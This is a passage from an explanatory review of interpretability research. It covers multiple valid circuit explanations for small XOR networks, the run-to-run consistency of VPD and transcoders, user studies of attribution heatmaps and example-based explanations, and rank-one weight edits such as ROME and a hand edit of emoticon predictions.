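Circuits seem more likely to have a single correct explanation, since they are meant to describe what happens inside one particular network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two kinds of search on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

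In one search, the researchers first looked for where the network computed XOR. They tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed it perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

A neuron can be interpreted in several ways because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Later neurons may be consistent with either interpretation.

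The other search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, the researchers replaced an intermediate value with the value it would have on a different input, both in the algorithm and in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

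As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

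The totals probably include many near-duplicates, since adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes a new circuit. Removing everything outside a circuit at once is also a mild test, and some of the circuits would fail VPD's requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. It's harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms passed a test that intervenes on the network's internal values.

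XOR is also an unusually easy task, so much of a network trained on it goes unused. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates increased, up to four. A language model has far more to compute per neuron, so it might have fewer explanations for a given behaviour than these results suggest.

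The problem persisted in a larger network. The researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Running VPD twice

Nobody can list every possible decomposition of a language model, but researchers can run a method again from a different random start and see whether it finds the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for VPD and for transcoders. For each part found in one run, they took the most similar part from the other run, and then averaged these cosine similarities:

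| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents joined into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way | 0.81 |
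| Cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way | 0.61 |

Whole subcomponents score lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their reading directions multiplied by that of their writing directions, so 0.7 on each side gives only 0.49. The scores are well above those of untrained VPD subcomponents, which were 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, but two runs on the same weights still produce mostly different parts.

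VPD could reach different decompositions of the same network for at least two reasons. The network may have many equally good decompositions, or VPD's training may stop at different imperfect ones. SPD recovered the known columns of the small superposition models almost exactly, so methods of this kind can find a single answer where one exists. The results on the language model don't show which reason applies.

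Transcoders trained in the usual way are much more consistent, but this doesn't show that their explanations are correct, since an edge detector is also perfectly consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues would choose mechanistic faithfulness over consistency if they couldn't have both. They suspect that a network may have a space of optimal decompositions, all of them faithful, since neural networks learn well partly because there are so many good solutions to find.

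### True mechanisms or useful descriptions

One conclusion is that the search for a network's true mechanisms can't succeed. If two incompatible algorithms both pass a test, passing it can't show that the network uses either one, and more data might not help. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying entities but give identical predictions.

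Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold instead that a network's own computations amount to a unique explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to match. Rescaling doesn't contradict this, because the rescaled network has different activations and can have its own explanation. Their standard compares activations at every layer. Many of the XOR explanations would fail it, because a circuit leaves out neurons and a logic gate reduces an activation to true or false. But this standard doesn't determine how to split the weights, because a split can meet it even with components that cancel, such as Q and −Q.

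Simplicity might be a way to choose between explanations, and it can rule out those with unnecessary parts. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they reject it because it is needlessly long and uses neurons with several unrelated meanings. In the XOR experiments, however, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

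A rule for simplicity can also produce a single answer merely by convention. Suppose we choose the scale of h₁ that makes a² + b² + u² as small as possible. The sum is 14 for the original weights, about 500 for the rescaled ones, and smallest, at about 13.4, when a and b are 1.16 times their original size. This rule is a convenient way to pick one version out of infinitely many, but it gives no evidence that the chosen version is the true one.

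Another way to choose between explanations is by the user's purpose. This works well for baselines, where the applicant's question determines the comparison, and it can also settle some disputes about mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over one method, whose critics argued that its interventions might activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Its defenders replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the network, which was enough for their purpose.

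That reply is weaker if the purpose is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two explanations can agree on all the data researchers have studied and disagree elsewhere. For example, the weights 2 and −1 give the same output as the weights 0.5 and 0.5 only when x₁ and x₂ are equal. Researchers can then look for an input, or a part of the network to remove, for which the explanations make different predictions. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so there was little left to try, but a language model offers far more chances to find such a case.

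## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Some explanations may be more useful than others for a particular job, even if a network has no single correct explanation. A doctor wants to know when to overrule a network's diagnosis, while an engineer may want to remove a fault without retraining the whole network. Researchers have mostly tested input attributions by asking people to predict a model's decisions or catch its mistakes, and parameter-based explanations by using them to change the model.

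### Predicting a model's decisions

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers in new cases. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea to test six attribution methods on people they recruited online. Participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. Some saw a heatmap with each image they studied, and others saw only the image. A control group saw heatmaps of whatever catches the eye in an image, which had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap during the tests, because heatmaps can give away the answer.

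One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The last was an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A method's utility score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, combined over the three rounds:

| Task | Final accuracy without heatmaps | Final accuracy with a top-scoring method | Utility of the six methods |
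|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 58.2% (plain gradients) | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The analyses covered 723 people, about 30 for each task and condition. Heatmaps helped people discover that the classifier was using the background, but had no significant effect for the foxes. Differences between the groups accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores for huskies and wolves, and 4.2% for leaves. The best method also depended on the task. Plain gradients tied for the lowest score on huskies and wolves and for the highest on leaves.

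A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help. Colin and colleagues suspect the problem is that a heatmap shows which part of an image matters, but not what about that part matters. When a heatmap highlights the background, viewers can easily see the difference between snow and grass. When it highlights a fox's ears, they still have to work out whether the shape or the colour matters. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes. But this correlation comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

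In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions from tables with five features, with the explanation in view. Every student who saw signed attribution scores ended up adding the scores on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. This works well if the scores satisfy completeness, but it requires no understanding of how the AI uses any feature. When students saw the scores without their signs, some ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the scores alone.

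In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of the heatmap itself. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made that stretch hard to find without help. Depending on the group, the heatmap marked the right stretch exactly or overlapped with it only partly. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more curves, where guessing would be right half the time:

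| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower at 70% overlap and 0.87 lower at 55%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with correct heatmaps, many participants stayed close to chance. Their difficulty was similar to that of people looking at the foxes, because the heatmap marked a place on the curve without showing whether to look for a peak or a valley. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it measures how much a wrong heatmap hurts accuracy but not how much having a heatmap helps.

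### Catching a model's mistakes

A person can predict a model's decisions well and still not notice which ones are wrong. Explanations can add to this problem. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones. In a second experiment, explanations had no significant effect compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

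Similar past cases may help people more than heatmaps of important features. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested both on people without special expertise, using one task with tables and one with text. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. People shown the important features did worse than the control group on the table task and better on the text task. The control group apparently received no AI advice, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

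Explanations can also combine examples and features. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours, the most similar known cases, with neighbours selected using features. Participants rated how correct the model's predictions seemed. They rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average with feature-guided neighbours and 2.83 with ordinary ones, while their ratings of correct predictions were almost the same. The type of neighbour had a moderate effect, accounting for 8.5% of the variation in how far people separated right from wrong predictions (partial eta squared = 0.085).

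Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a model of bicycle hire with known faults. They had trained it on too little data, so it predicted, for example, more demand in high winds. Participants studied plots of how each feature affected the prediction, then made their own predictions for new cases. Their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model went wrong, they chose the right range of values about 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

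This preliminary study compared a chatbot with written guidance and found that they worked equally well. Everyone saw the plots, so the study can't show that the plots were responsible for how well participants did. Participants had also received feedback during practice, and most people already know that fewer people cycle in strong wind. The model was a type designed to be readable, not a neural network, so its plots showed exactly how it used each feature, which an attribution method applied to a network can't guarantee.

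Language models can also explain themselves in words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that Hong and Roth compared these rationales with feature attributions put into words, and found the rationales much more useful for predicting how a model would respond to an altered input. But the paper warns that when a language model stands in for the human participant, it can predict the answer without using the explanation. Studies of this kind have to rule that out before crediting the explanation.

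### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Changing a model's behaviour requires changing its inputs, activations or weights. Levin and colleagues corrected mistakes by fine-tuning a few salient filters on a single image. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to change one fact in a language model without fine-tuning it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first uses a method called causal tracing to find where the model retrieves a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For MLP layers, restoring activations had the strongest effect in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

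The edit treats the second weight matrix W of such a layer as a memory. The activations for "Space Needle" are a key, k, and the matrix's output Wk is the value stored under it. The editor finds a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix so that k retrieves v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The added matrix has rank one. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and describes how the entries of a key vary together. Including C keeps the average change to other keys' values as small as possible.

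Suppose W turns the key (1, 0) into (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the editor wants (1, 0) to retrieve (0, 2). If C is the identity matrix, the edit adds (−2, 2) times the key's first entry to the output. The key (0, 1) still retrieves (0, 1), but (1, 1) now retrieves (0, 3) instead of (2, 1). An edit can therefore affect other subjects whose keys overlap with the edited subject's key.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Tracing results were related to the success of the edit in one of several variants of the task, but even there, knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

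An edit can work in a layer other than the one causal tracing identifies, partly because a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one retrieved, and an earlier layer can change what later ones receive. Tracing looks for activations that can restore the old answer, while editing looks for weights that can produce a new one. Causal tracing may still be right about where the model retrieves a fact, but that location may be of little use to someone editing the model, and a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was.

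Researchers have since edited text-to-image models and used the features of sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted knowledge. In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues count targeted changes to a model among the most practical results of interpretability, though they call them "not yet fully practical". They also cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability-based methods.

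### Editing emoticons by hand

Changing one of VPD's subcomponents is also a rank-one edit, but VPD has already split the matrix into pieces, so the editor starts with a piece whose role seems clear. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. For example, the model should predict "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon. But colons, slashes and equals signs mostly occur in other kinds of text, where the predictions should stay the same. Always predicting "o" after a colon would ruin those predictions.

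They found six subcomponents in the third layer that are active on the first character of emoticons and rarely elsewhere, and edited one of them. The researchers kept V, the direction that this subcomponent reads, and replaced U, the direction that it writes:

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

û is the direction that raises the model's score for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs the minus sign because this subcomponent's reading, V·x, is negative at emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6û, which pushes the model towards "o". The edit changes almost nothing where the reading is close to zero.

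The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure its side effects, the researchers compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on general text where the subcomponent was unimportant. They also compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the additions to predict "o" at emoticons and keep the surrounding predictions unchanged.

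With ten training examples, LoRA balanced the intended effect against side effects better than the hand edit did near the emoticons, but worse in text generally. With 947 examples, it did better on both. So the hand edit's main advantages are that it needs no training examples and that someone can say what it does.

Even that advantage is hard to assess from this comparison, because VPD supplied the examples for LoRA. The researchers chose places where the subcomponent was important, so they didn't need another way to find emoticons. They also measured success only where this subcomponent was active, which left out any emoticon that the model handled entirely through the other five.

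Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They describe the investigation as very preliminary. They think a better choice of writing direction could reduce the side effects, because the fourth layer also reads what the edited subcomponent writes. They think the approach is promising when labelled examples are scarce or an edit needs to be understandable.

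They also suggest using subcomponents to study training. Each training step is a direction in parameter space, so researchers could describe it as strengthening some subcomponents and weakening others. They could also decompose only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, to find out what fine-tuning changed. With input attribution, researchers could compare the two models' behaviour on chosen inputs, but could not tell which weights were responsible.

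### Who can use which explanation

Explaining a network by its parameters requires access to them, and companies often keep them private. As a result, Orgad and colleagues point out, outside researchers often cannot apply interpretability methods to the most powerful models, even though concern about those models motivates much of the research. The company can apply the methods itself and publish its findings, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account.

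A customer who can send a model many inputs can use LIME or occlusion without access to the weights. Someone affected by the model's decision may not be able to do this. A bank, for example, is unlikely to let a rejected loan applicant submit many altered copies of her application. She depends on the bank for an explanation, and she can act on it only if it refers to something she can change or dispute, so a list of the model's subcomponents would not help her even if the bank published it.

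According to Orgad and colleagues, doctors want explanations in terms of their own field, while auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. Developers can use methods that change a model's behaviour, so they are the most obvious audience for explanations by parameters. But they need readable results too. The paper gives "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding too vague to help someone fix a fault.

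In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explanations for particular users cannot replace an understanding of how the whole system works. They accept that LIME helps people choose between classifiers, and that people affected by a decision benefit from knowing which changes to the input would have reversed it. But neither kind of explanation is enough to predict how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations. There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all, so they want researchers to study a network's working parts as biologists study an organism, although this takes far more time and labour.

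CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on it. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it would not explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the error easy to understand and to predict for other labels. This is a good reason to look inside the network, but not specifically to explain it by its weights, since the researchers examined what activates the neurons.

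Regulators may need both kinds of explanation. Kästner and Crook quote the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. A heatmap may help an overseer question one decision, but finding a general limitation requires studying many decisions or the mechanism behind them. Certifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is harder still, and Orgad and colleagues consider that problem largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

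### Judging explanations by decisions

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research partly by what people can do with it. They call research actionable if its findings guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or helping a doctor decide when to trust it. Research is more actionable when researchers specify the action more precisely and test its benefits more thoroughly. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and not only with each other.

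By this standard, the emoticon edit does well on precision but less well on benefit, since LoRA beat it when given enough examples. Heatmaps are good for finding that a classifier relies on snow, but bad for explaining why it misclassifies foxes. These judgments are more informative than a general claim that a method makes models understandable.

David Bau, one of the researchers behind the rank-one edit, defends curiosity-driven research. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), as Orgad and colleagues summarise it, he argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree and do not ask every study to have an immediate application, and their examples support his argument. Earlier researchers described MLP layers as key-value memories without recommending any particular action, and later researchers based editing methods on that description.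 The discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of language model.

Orgad and colleagues also argue in their position paper that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really works. Hase and colleagues weaken this argument by showing that an edit can work in a layer that the explanation did not identify. The position paper partly allows for this by requiring that changing the part an explanation identifies has the predicted effect, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and works better than changing other parts. Causal tracing failed to meet the last requirement as a guide to editing.

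Judging explanations by the decisions people make with them would also allow a direct comparison between explanations by inputs and by parameters. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison. The user studies tested features and examples but not parameters, and the emoticon edit was not compared with a repair based on input features. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on message headers, could be used for such a test. One group of engineers could see which words drove the predictions and clean the training data, while another could see which parameters were responsible and edit them. Researchers could then compare the repaired classifiers on posts without headers and count how many previously correct predictions each repair had made wrong.
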